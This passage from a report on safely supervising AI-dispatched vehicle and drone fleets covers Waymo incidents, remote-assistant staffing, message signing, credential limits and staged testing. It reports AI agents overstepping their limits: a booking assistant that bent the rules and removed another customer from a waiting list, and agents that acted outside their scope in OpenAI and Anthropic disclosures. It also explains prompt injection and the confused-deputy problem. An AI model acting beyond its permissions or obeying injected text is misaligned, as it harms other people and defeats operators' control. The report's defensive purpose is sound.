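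Companies must also report "vehicle immobilization", meaning that a driverless car has stopped in a traffic lane and can't continue unless someone retrieves or drives it. They must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Most of the blackout's 1,593 stops wouldn't count under this definition, because the cars drove on by themselves. The CPUC's two-minute measure counts them, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. An operator that wants to find its own staffing problems should record every long wait, including those after which the car drives on by itself.

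### Calls from police and fire crews

During the blackout, San Francisco's 911 service received about 40% more calls than on an average day, though most were unrelated to driverless cars. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, its dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

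According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals when a driverless car is in their way. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive. Every step takes a firefighter away from the emergency. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected that this makes first responders "default roadside assistance".

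Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved during the blackout, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals.

The emergency line needs its own staff, because a call about a blocked ambulance shouldn't wait behind requests about dark signals. A few people might be enough. The city's 31 calls, including time on hold, amount to about one call in progress half the time, but one person wouldn't be enough because calls come in bunches and other callers may have used the line too. The staff would also need the authority to send a field crew or have an assistant deal with the car immediately.

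Under California's new rules, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of being told to. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026. A company could send the order to leave in time and still have cars in the zone if those cars couldn't move until an assistant answered.

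### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Three days after those provisions took effect, Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again. Crowds were leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, and unplanned road closures made the jam worse. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) cites NBC News' report of at least a dozen stopped Waymo cars, while The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) refers to dozens. Several had run out of charge, and some needed a tow. A driver quoted by EVwire waited almost two hours for crews to remove the cars in front of him.

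More remote assistants wouldn't have helped the cars with flat batteries, which needed field crews. Tow trucks also have to get through the same traffic. Suppose ten vans from the example fleet have flat batteries and the operator has two tow trucks, each taking 40 minutes per van. The trucks will take three hours and 20 minutes to clear them all.

A dispatch supervisor can prevent much of this if she acts before the jam forms. She knows when the fireworks end, so she can keep vans with little charge away from the bridge. She can also raise the minimum battery charge for the evening. If a stationary van uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and heating, it will use 6 kilowatt-hours in a two-hour jam, on top of what it needs for its trip.

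### When the assistant is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

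This account comes from a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo had already recalled its software in December over similar cases.

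The preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the car was stopped, which may have made the bus look as though it had finished loading. The assistant was in Michigan, so the mistake didn't come from the Philippine centres. Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information, but the report doesn't mention one.

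The case also weakens the assurance all seven companies gave the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car requested help with the bus's signals, presumably because its software could not interpret them reliably, so it had little independent evidence for rejecting the answer.

Wrongly telling a vehicle to go is much worse than wrongly telling it to wait, as at a depot gate. The operator could therefore require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a vehicle pass a school bus. Checking every answer twice would halve the team's capacity, so the rule should cover only the few questions where a mistake could be fatal.

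### How many machines one person can supervise

The queue formula also gives a limit for one person. If each machine runs for D minutes between requests and each request takes T minutes, she can serve at most

D/T + 1

machines without a lasting queue. Researchers who study how people work with robots call this number "fan-out". With eight minutes between requests and one minute per answer, the limit is nine machines, but she would have no time to rest or to think about a hard case.

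Experiments suggest that supervisors need substantial idle time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets. Performance and situational awareness were clearly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The results also suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. Capping workload at 70% lowers the limit from nine machines to six and raises the number of assistants needed in the blackout example from 89 to 127.

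One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied American military field exercises in which one commander directed more than 100 ground and air robots by setting tasks for groups and leaving the details to software. Estimates of the commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. A supervisor who has to judge separately whether each of 100 vans may pass a closed road couldn't rely on group orders.

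Neither experiment tested supervisors who do the same work for months, mostly with nothing going wrong. Most of the legal rules described earlier don't set a ratio either, so the operator has to find one by testing its own staff on a simulated bad day. It should measure wrong answers as well as waiting times. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, but giving handling time too much weight could encourage hasty answers.

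Shift length needs the same testing. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at the screen. Both have fatigue rules, but neither company's letter compares error rates at the start and end of a shift.

People may also trust a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, then staged an emergency with smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. The volunteers were in an unfamiliar building, so a trained dispatcher might be more sceptical. Still, this result and the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggest that warning supervisors about the agent's errors won't be enough to make them check its proposals.

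The operator can check whether supervisors catch the agent's mistakes by adding test proposals with known mistakes to their queue. For example, the agent might propose returning a van to service although its brake inspection is missing. The software must prevent a test proposal from taking effect if someone approves it. If supervisors approve many of these tests, the operator can give them more time per request or reduce the number of machines each person covers.

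## Protecting orders and limiting access

Supervisors and monitors can judge an order only by the data they receive, and an attacker may have falsified that data or the order itself. An operator therefore needs to protect every step between a sensor reading and a machine's movement, and to limit the damage if an attacker deceives the agent or takes it over.

### Following one order

Suppose the agent orders a drone carrying blood samples to land on the hospital pad at 14:50.

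| Step | What someone could falsify | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A camera shows that the pad is clear | The picture, by replaying an old one | The drone arrives over an occupied pad |
| The drone reports its position | The satellite signals it relies on | The drone leaves its route without detecting the error |
| The hospital's agent confirms the slot | The sender's identity | The drone flies to a pad nobody has reserved |
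| The fleet's agent picks a booking tool | The tool's description | The booking goes to an outsider |
| The depot sends the order to land | The order, by forging it or resending an old one | The drone lands in the wrong place or at the wrong time |
| The drone runs its flight software | A software update | Every drone with the update may misbehave |

A false update could do the most harm. A replayed picture affects one landing, but Huq and Reyes warn that a hijacked update channel could alter thousands of devices at once.

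An agent chooses a tool by reading a short description of what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Outsiders may also publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of real tools.

### Proving who sent a message

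Many drones receive their orders through MAVLink, the protocol in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests. By default, MAVLink doesn't make senders prove who they are. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in a public register of security flaws, rates the severity of this at 9.8 out of 10 on one scale and 9.3 on another. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) lists transport and emergency services among the sectors concerned. *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, from the makers of the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, says the default is intentional, for development and testing. If an operator leaves the default unchanged, anyone who can reach the drone's link has as much control over the drone as the depot does.

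PX4's remedy is message signing, in which the drone and its ground station share a secret key. The sender calculates a short code from the key, the message and the time, and attaches it to the message. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, this adds 13 bytes to each message, which take about a thousandth of a second to send on the 100-kilobit field radio described earlier. Signed messages are still readable, so an operator that wants to keep them private needs an encrypted radio or network connection.

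Managing the keys takes more work than sending the codes. Staff have to install each drone's key before the drone uses an open link, because until then anyone on the link can install one and lock the depot out. PX4 doesn't replace keys automatically, and if the depot loses one, someone has to go to the drone and either delete the key from the memory card or reload the software. PX4 also accepts a few safety messages without a signature, including warnings of nearby aircraft, and nobody has audited its signing code.

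If the agent and the dispatcher share a key, the drone can verify that an order came from someone with the key, but not which of them sent it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that each agent have its own keys. With public-key signatures, an agent signs orders with a private key, and the drone checks them with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

Signatures designed to resist quantum computers can be long. A forum post, *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, lists one at 4,627 bytes, compared with 40 bytes for a shared-key check. Sending that signature over the field radio would take 0.37 seconds, which is acceptable for a landing order but not for commands that a drone receives several times a second.

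Software updates need signatures too. Huq and Reyes recommend that machines verify every software image and that operators install updates in batches. Batches matter because a signed update can still be faulty, or come from a supplier whose systems have been broken into. However, batching also means that an urgent fix reaches the last van later.

### Signing the expiry time with the order

If the signature also covers an order's time limit, nobody can extend the limit or reuse the order the next day.

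MAVLink's message signing doesn't give an order an expiry time. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* requires time stamps to keep increasing within each stream of messages, which normally blocks a replayed message. According to PX4, however, most drones are shut down by removing the battery, which usually resets the stored time stamp to its value from when the key was last set. A replayed message may then be harder to detect. Each order therefore still needs its own expiry time and sequence number.

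For "propose and wait" orders, the drone's monitor can require the supervisor's signature as well as the agent's. A compromised agent could then propose a flight over a new area but couldn't start one. This works only if the supervisor's key is on a device the agent can't use.

A drone that gets the time from satellites needs a second time source to enforce expiry times, because false signals could change its clock as well as its position. Requiring two signatures also means that a broken tablet in the dispatch room can delay a legitimate flight.

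### Giving each agent only the access it needs

Signatures don't help if someone takes over the agent that signs, so the operator should restrict what each agent's credentials allow. In the example fleet, one agent could reorder charging, another could launch drones on approved routes, and a third could text customers. Someone who took over the texting agent could send customers unwanted texts but couldn't move a drone.

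The restriction fails if agents trust every request that comes from inside the fleet. If the routing agent diverts a van whenever the texting agent asks, a customer who can influence the texting agent can redirect vans. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. To prevent it, the routing agent's tools should check that whoever made the original request is allowed to divert a van.

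The software should also check permissions for every request. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a central check on each request, but if that check runs in a distant data centre, the depot stops working when its connection fails. A separate program on the depot server can run the check instead.

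Narrow access makes agents less useful in unusual situations. In the first blood-sample example, the agent needed access to a van, a drone and a landing pad. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set minimum access when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. The draft covers office and business software, not fleets. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. One partial answer is temporary access, such as permission to book the hospital pad for the next 15 minutes.

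The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, an agent might be allowed to assign parcels, but letting it launch drones over a city would be hard to justify.

### Keeping text separate from instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to interpret in the same form, so it may follow a sentence in a delivery note, an email or a tool's reply as if the operator had written it. This is called prompt injection. Meyer and Larmanjat call it a "prompt-to-physical exploit" when it could cause physical damage.

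The form in the hybrid planner described earlier offers some protection, as long as the model that fills it in can't call any tools and the planner receives only fixed fields, such as a gate and two times. If the site manager's message also contains an instruction to send every van home, the form has no field for it. A free-text "notes" field would let such an instruction reach the planner.

This method loses information. If the manager writes that the gate is open but the road behind it is icy, the form may leave out the ice. The method also can't detect lies, so a false message that the gate is closed will still divert vans. Filters that look for suspicious instructions can help with text that doesn't fit a form, but the Australian Signals Directorate expects such controls to provide only a partial defence.

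The operator can keep a list of approved tools with fixed versions and write the tool descriptions itself, in plain language. Staff then have to review each new version before the agent can use it.

### Cross-checking sensors

Huq and Reyes recommend combining different kinds of sensor and flagging readings that don't fit. A drone flying at 15 metres a second can't move 500 metres in two seconds, so a jump that large in its satellite position indicates an error. A second satellite receiver might pick up the same false signal, so the drone needs a different kind of evidence, such as motion sensors or a camera that recognises landmarks. At the pad, a weight sensor can reveal that a picture of an empty pad is out of date.

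The extra sensors add weight and use battery power. They also sometimes disagree when nobody has interfered with them. If the fleet makes 100 drone flights a day and the check wrongly flags one flight in 200, a drone will divert needlessly every other day on average. With only two sensors, the drone may not be able to tell which is wrong, so it should act on the more cautious reading.

### Withdrawing access when the link is down

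If someone takes over an agent, the operator has to withdraw its credentials quickly. This is straightforward when the link works. *Nexus* (2026) tested a queued command for an Android phone, valid for 120 seconds. When the phone's credentials were still valid, it completed the command within about 11 seconds in all six trials. When the server had replaced the credentials, the phone never completed the command until someone paired it again. But the command stayed in the queue, so an operator that withdraws an agent's access should also delete the orders waiting for it.

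Suppose head office discovers that someone has taken over the agent on a depot server, but the depot has lost its internet connection. The agent can still send orders to vans over local radio, and the vans have no way to detect that they should refuse them. Meyer and Larmanjat want operators to be able to halt rogue agents even in disconnected environments, but they don't explain how.

Research on communication between vehicles has dealt with a similar problem for years. One approach sends every vehicle a list of withdrawn credentials. But *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) notes that distributing a full list can take longer than a trip, and it cites an average daily commute of 46 minutes. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes including withdrawals in a regular "heartbeat" message.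 A vehicle expects these messages, so it can detect when they stop arriving.

The other approach is to let credentials expire unless head office renews them. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) points out that a vehicle with a week's supply of credentials may keep using them for up to seven days after the system blocks it.

Credentials that expire sooner reduce this gap but also limit how long agents can work without a link. A ten-minute credential lets an agent work through an outage of up to ten minutes, even if it has been compromised. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated mission, the link failed for four minutes, so a two-minute credential would have interrupted the mission. No lifetime avoids this conflict, because the vans can't check during an outage whether head office would have renewed the credential.

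#### Limiting the number of orders

An operator can also limit how many orders a credential covers. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, shows that with a time limit, the possible harm grows with the agent's speed:

unauthorised actions ≤ actions per second × credential lifetime in seconds

An agent that takes 100 actions a second can take up to 6,000 unauthorised actions with a credential that lasts 60 seconds. In Parakhin's simulation, limiting each credential to 50 actions reduced the maximum to 50, however fast the agent worked. Immediately sending a notice to withdraw the credential still allowed 500, because the notice took time to arrive, and a single offline agent could stall that method altogether. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity software, and the results come from simulated business systems.

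In a fleet, the vans or the depot's access program would have to count the agent's orders, since a compromised agent could report a false total. Separate limits also add up, so if each of 20 vans accepts ten orders before it needs a renewal, the agent can still issue 200. During a busy outage, an uncompromised agent would use up its orders just when the depot needed it most.

#### Different lifetimes for different orders

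The operator can ease the conflict by giving riskier permissions shorter lifetimes. The example fleet might use these.

| Permission | Lasts without renewal | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Assign parcels to idle vans | 8 hours | Vans finish their jobs and wait |
| Reroute vans along approved streets | 1 hour | Vans keep their last valid routes |
| Divert drones to approved landing sites | 20 minutes, longer than a full battery lasts | Drones use their stored landing sites |
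| Launch drones | 5 minutes | Drones stay on their pads |
| Release vans from a depot | No time at all | The gate stays shut |

When a permission expires, the machine's own fallback must still work. A drone whose agent has lost its authority still has to land.

Expiring permissions also give attackers a way to stop the fleet. Under the design in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), agents may not act after too long out of contact, and the paper acknowledges that anyone who can block the link can halt every agent in the area. It recommends backup routes to the authority that renews permissions. For a fleet, these could be a second mobile network and a satellite link, both with monthly fees.

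During an outage, head office also can't confirm that a withdrawal has worked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that the status should then be "indeterminate" unless the authority has a fixed end. If the authority ends at 10:20, the supervisor's screen should show "may still be active until 10:20" rather than "withdrawn".

#### Withdrawing only part of an agent's access

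Withdrawing too much access can ground machines that are safe to use. If both depots' servers may direct a drone and someone compromises one server, the drone should still accept orders from the other. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single grant of authority and leaving the others in place, with signed evidence that the receiver can check for itself. PX4's shared keys don't support this, so staff would have to change the key on every drone and ground station that uses it. PX4 also doesn't allow key changes while a drone's motors are armed.

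When an agent loses its authority, outside organisations need to know as well. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the operator may still be bound under common law by a deal the agent makes afterwards, if the other party acted in good faith and had no notice. The operator should keep a list of the hospitals, charging companies and road authorities its agents deal with, so that it can warn them quickly.

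### Why an agent's own restraint is not enough

Instructing the agent to stay within its role is an unreliable way to avoid some of these drawbacks, because the model has to interpret the instruction and may misread it or give more weight to its goal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal.

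More capable systems have had similar problems. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an Anthropic disclosure covered by Anadolu Agency described agents that acted outside their permitted scope. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

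None of these software tasks involved a fleet, so they can't show how often a dispatch agent would exceed its authority. An agent that can write and run its own programs has many more ways to overstep than one that can only choose from a short list of fleet orders. That difference shrinks if the fleet's agent also writes code or commands, as Scout AI's Fury does.

The gym case applies most directly, because landing pads also have booking systems. An agent told to deliver blood samples by 14:50 might cancel another drone's slot if its credentials allow it. The other drone could already be in the air, with too little charge to go elsewhere. An instruction not to cancel other bookings may work most of the time, but a booking system that lets the agent cancel only its own doesn't rely on the agent to comply.

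## Testing before authority is widened

Signatures and narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but an operator also needs evidence that the agent's orders are sound before it stops requiring sign-off for any of them. No single test can provide that evidence. A simulation can include a once-in-ten-years storm that months of trials on real roads may miss, but its roads are only as realistic as its programmers made them. It therefore makes sense to test in stages, starting with those that put nobody at risk.

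### From simulation to live orders

In a simulation, the agent sends orders to simulated vans and drones, and the software calculates what happens. Engineers can run the same Monday a thousand times with different road closures, or have the agent give the same order 20 times in ten minutes to look for the batch effects in the inventory. These tests can show whether the agent keeps to its limits, but only in the situations they include. The program that grades the results also needs testing, because a weak check, like the one in the wildfire simulation, passes plans that it should fail.

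Next, engineers replay recorded days, giving the agent the messages, positions and battery readings that the dispatchers had at the time. This tests it on real spelling mistakes and late data, but the recording doesn't change in response to the agent's decisions. If the dispatcher sent van 7 south at 10:05 and the agent sends it north, the recording will still show the van in the south at 10:10. Engineers should reset the agent to the recorded state after each decision and judge each decision separately. They should also keep some days back for a final test, since an agent they have tuned on the same 30 days will probably do well on those days.

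Engineers then cause faults on purpose, using real servers and machines in a closed yard. They might unplug the link between the depots, set a drone's clock 20 seconds slow, or restart a server halfway through an order. This shows whether the monitors, expiry times and fallbacks work as designed. Faults can also occur together, and ten kinds of fault make 45 possible pairs. For example, a fallback that copes with a lost link may fail if the clock is also wrong.

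When the agent runs in parallel, it receives live data and writes orders, but the software doesn't send them, and dispatchers run the fleet as usual. The operator can measure how often the orders are ready in time and how often they differ from the dispatchers' choices. Someone has to judge each difference, because the dispatcher isn't always right. This stage can't reveal a jam the agent would have caused, because no van follows its orders.

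In a small live trial, with perhaps four vans and one drone, each order takes effect only after a supervisor approves it. The agent now has to deal with the results of its own decisions, such as a booking that fails. The operator should count every unsafe order as a failure, even if the supervisor rejects it before it does any harm. Four vans are too few to congest a narrow lane, so a clean trial doesn't justify raising the caps.

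Finally, the operator removes the sign-off requirement for one kind of order at a time, starting with one that is easy to undo, such as assigning parcels to idle vans. If it removed sign-off for parcel assignment, rerouting and drone launches on the same day and late deliveries doubled, it would struggle to tell which change was the cause. For some orders, such as returning a repaired van to service, the agent may always have to propose the action and wait for approval.

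The example fleet might set these conditions.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent keeps every limit in all scenarios from the inventory, including batches | An order breaks a limit; engineers change the agent and start again |
| Replay | Reviewers find no order that could have injured someone on the days kept back | They find one; it becomes a new simulation scenario |
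| Deliberate faults | Every machine reaches its planned fallback, for single faults and the likeliest pairs | A machine does anything else; engineers repair the cause and repeat the simulation |
| Running in parallel | In 60 days, no order could have injured someone and 99% were ready in time | A dangerous order appears; the agent returns to replay |
| Small live fleet with sign-off | In 60 days, supervisors reject no dangerous order and catch nearly all the test proposals with known mistakes | The agent proposes a dangerous order; it returns to running in parallel |
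| One kind of order without sign-off | That kind has enough clean orders to support the operator's claim; the next kind can follow | An order does harm; sign-off returns the same day |

The figures are only examples. The operator should write down its own before each stage begins, because it is tempting to lower a threshold that the agent has just missed.

### When the same input gives different orders

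Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computing on the Fly* that fleets of AI-driven drones can fail tests they have already passed, whereas ordinary software testing assumes that a program which passes once will pass again. They wrote the report for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, after a workshop of 47 experts in December 2025, so it offers expert judgement, not experimental results.

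Deep learning models may give different outputs for identical inputs, so a tester has to run each case many times. Tuzov and colleagues tried each command five times. If an agent gets a case wrong one time in ten, five runs have only a 41% chance of revealing the error, and a 95% chance requires 29 runs.

A model may also satisfy a constraint throughout training and then break it in a new situation. The monitor has to catch orders that break the constraint, so it needs its own tests. Engineers can test it by replacing the agent with a program written to send bad orders.

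Agents that each work well alone can still coordinate badly. Butler and colleagues warn that methods that work in simulation may produce oscillations or deadlocks with real vehicles. Suppose two depots each have an agent that sends vans to whichever depot has more free chargers, and both agents rely on a count that is a minute old. Both send their vans to the second depot, find a minute later that it is full, and send them all to the first. A simulator that delivers every reading instantly wouldn't reproduce this oscillation.

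The report also describes why AI services are hard to build on when the supplier hides their workings. Engineers can't reason about how such a service might fail. An operator that rents a language model should at least have a contract that fixes the version.

Butler and colleagues expect shared test sites with realistic faults to take two to three years, and methods for proving properties of large neural networks to take five to eight. An operator building a fleet now can't wait for such proofs. Their report's certification proposal is more practical for now. Regulators would approve specific uses in specific contexts, then revise the list as evidence accumulates. A fleet can apply the same idea to its authority table, for example by letting drones launch without sign-off only on approved routes, in daylight and in light wind.

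### How many clean orders are enough

Suppose each order has a probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability of no harmful order in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is

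p ≈ 3/n

The operator needs about 300,000 orders without a harmful one to show that fewer than one in 100,000 is harmful. At 5,000 orders a day, that takes 60 days. The target isn't especially strict, because a rate of one in 100,000 would still produce a harmful order every 20 days on average.

The calculation looks much worse for the rare orders that could do most harm.

| Kind of order | Orders a day | Upper bound after 60 clean days | Time to show under 1 in 100,000 |
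|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60 days |
| Assign a parcel | 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 150 days |
| Launch a drone | 100 | 1 in 2,000 | About 8 years |
| Return a repaired van to service | 2 | 1 in 40 | About 410 years |

An operator that quotes only the total is mostly counting parcels. For returning vans to service, no realistic trial can replace the technician's sign-off.

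If one harmful order occurs, the operator needs about 474,000 orders, or 95 days, without a second harmful order to support the same claim. It also has to choose the length of the trial in advance. If it planned 300,000 orders and extended the trial to 474,000 only after a single failure, it would wrongly pass an agent whose true rate is one harmful order in 100,000 about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. The bound also depends on reviewers catching the harmful orders, and if they catch only half, it doubles to 6/n.

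Orders on the same day aren't independent, which weakens the figure further. On a dry day with working traffic signals, 5,000 orders face much the same conditions and provide little evidence about snow. If the cause of harm affects a whole day, as the San Francisco blackout did, the operator has 60 trials rather than 300,000. The upper bound is then 3/60, or 5%, which is compatible with about 18 bad days a year.

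A new model may make different mistakes, so strictly the count restarts at zero with each update. If the supplier replaces the model every 30 days, no version issues more than 150,000 orders, and the bound never falls below one in 50,000. Keeping an old version longer avoids this but delays corrections. The operator can repeat the replay and fault tests on each new version within days, though the tests may not cover what the update changed.

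### Waymo and stopped school buses

A software update introduced a dangerous fault in Waymo's driverless taxis, even though they had driven far more miles than any delivery fleet would in a trial. Their driving system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

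The older features hadn't caused this behaviour before, so a test of either part alone could have missed it. A fleet can have the same problem if it improves only its traffic forecasts. Better forecasts might make an old rule for cancelling late jobs apply in new cases, so the operator should retest every kind of order that uses the forecasts.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo found this case through field monitoring and later recognised it as the first. In October, its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it in batches between 5 and 17 November. The last batch came 56 days after the first known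 case. Waymo links 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December, when all 3,067 vehicles already had the new software.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In that letter, the agency asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For this fault, the n in 3/n is the number of those encounters, not the 100 million miles. Waymo's chief safety officer says in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is right, an average over all driving can hide poor behaviour in one uncommon situation.

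The correction didn't end the violations. The Austin school district, Austin ISD, counted five after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, since the rollout took until 17 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that two or three more violations followed. The car park may have lacked the traffic that made the cars move off. At least one later case also involved a remote assistant's wrong answer, which a test of the car alone wouldn't reveal.

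On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after every car received the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so the cars probably encountered fewer of them than its length suggests.

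The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. A fleet operator can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing with the city beforehand on when the operator will restore sign-off or stop a service.

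### Restricting first and repairing later

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo did not yet have a repair, but the same day it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at more of the times and places with a higher risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

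Waymo's cars had also been entering motorway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its service dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again until it had found and addressed the root causes.

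The condition for lifting the April restriction was apparently too narrow. Better handling of closures didn't help enough when a car failed to recognise the roadworks in front of it or prioritised avoiding another hazard. The later software addresses both problems and slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Remote assistants can also do more to help in these zones, so safety no longer depends entirely on the car staying out of them.

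| Fault | Vehicles | Driving restricted | New software on every vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | No restriction in the filing | 56 days after the first known case |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | The same day | Still in development 16 days later |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | After the April events, and again in May | 79 days after the first listed event |

Waymo hadn't finished deploying the software remedy when it first filed the construction-zone recall with NHTSA on 17 June. Motorway driving began to resume on 25 June, and the last cars had received the software by 29 June.

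A delivery fleet can restrict its agent just as quickly by moving an order back to "propose and wait" in the authority table. The change takes effect once each depot server has the new table, while a repaired model has to go through the tests again. Waymo also owns all its cars, so it can update them without asking anyone, but a company that sells an orchestrator to 50 operators has to contact each one and check whether it has installed the correction.

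### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the example fleet, one claim might be that the agent can safely reroute up to nine vans in ten minutes along approved streets without sign-off. That claim would rest on smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Fault tests would support the claim that the monitor rejects closed streets, and timed trials the claim that supervisors can reverse a bad route. The case must also state its assumptions, such as that the list of approved streets is up to date. If a school opens on one of those streets, the argument may fail even if the software hasn't changed.

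UL 4600 is an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous products. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, alone or in a team such as a platoon. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a draft version, explains that the standard sets out claims the manufacturer must support with arguments and evidence. To claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough, for example, the manufacturer must at least give the rates at which it misses real objects and detects ones that aren't there. The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests.

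*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it. The standard's test is whether the overall risk is acceptable, so a fleet could in principle offset a dangerous launch rule with very safe parcel assignment. Reviewers should therefore start with the case's definition of acceptable risk and ask who bears that risk. UL Standards & Engagement, the standard's publisher, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

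The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) includes long lists of hazards and topics to consider. The lists were written for light road vehicles, though many of the items were expected to apply to other autonomous systems. The operator of a mixed fleet will need to add its own items, such as two depots booking the same landing pad.

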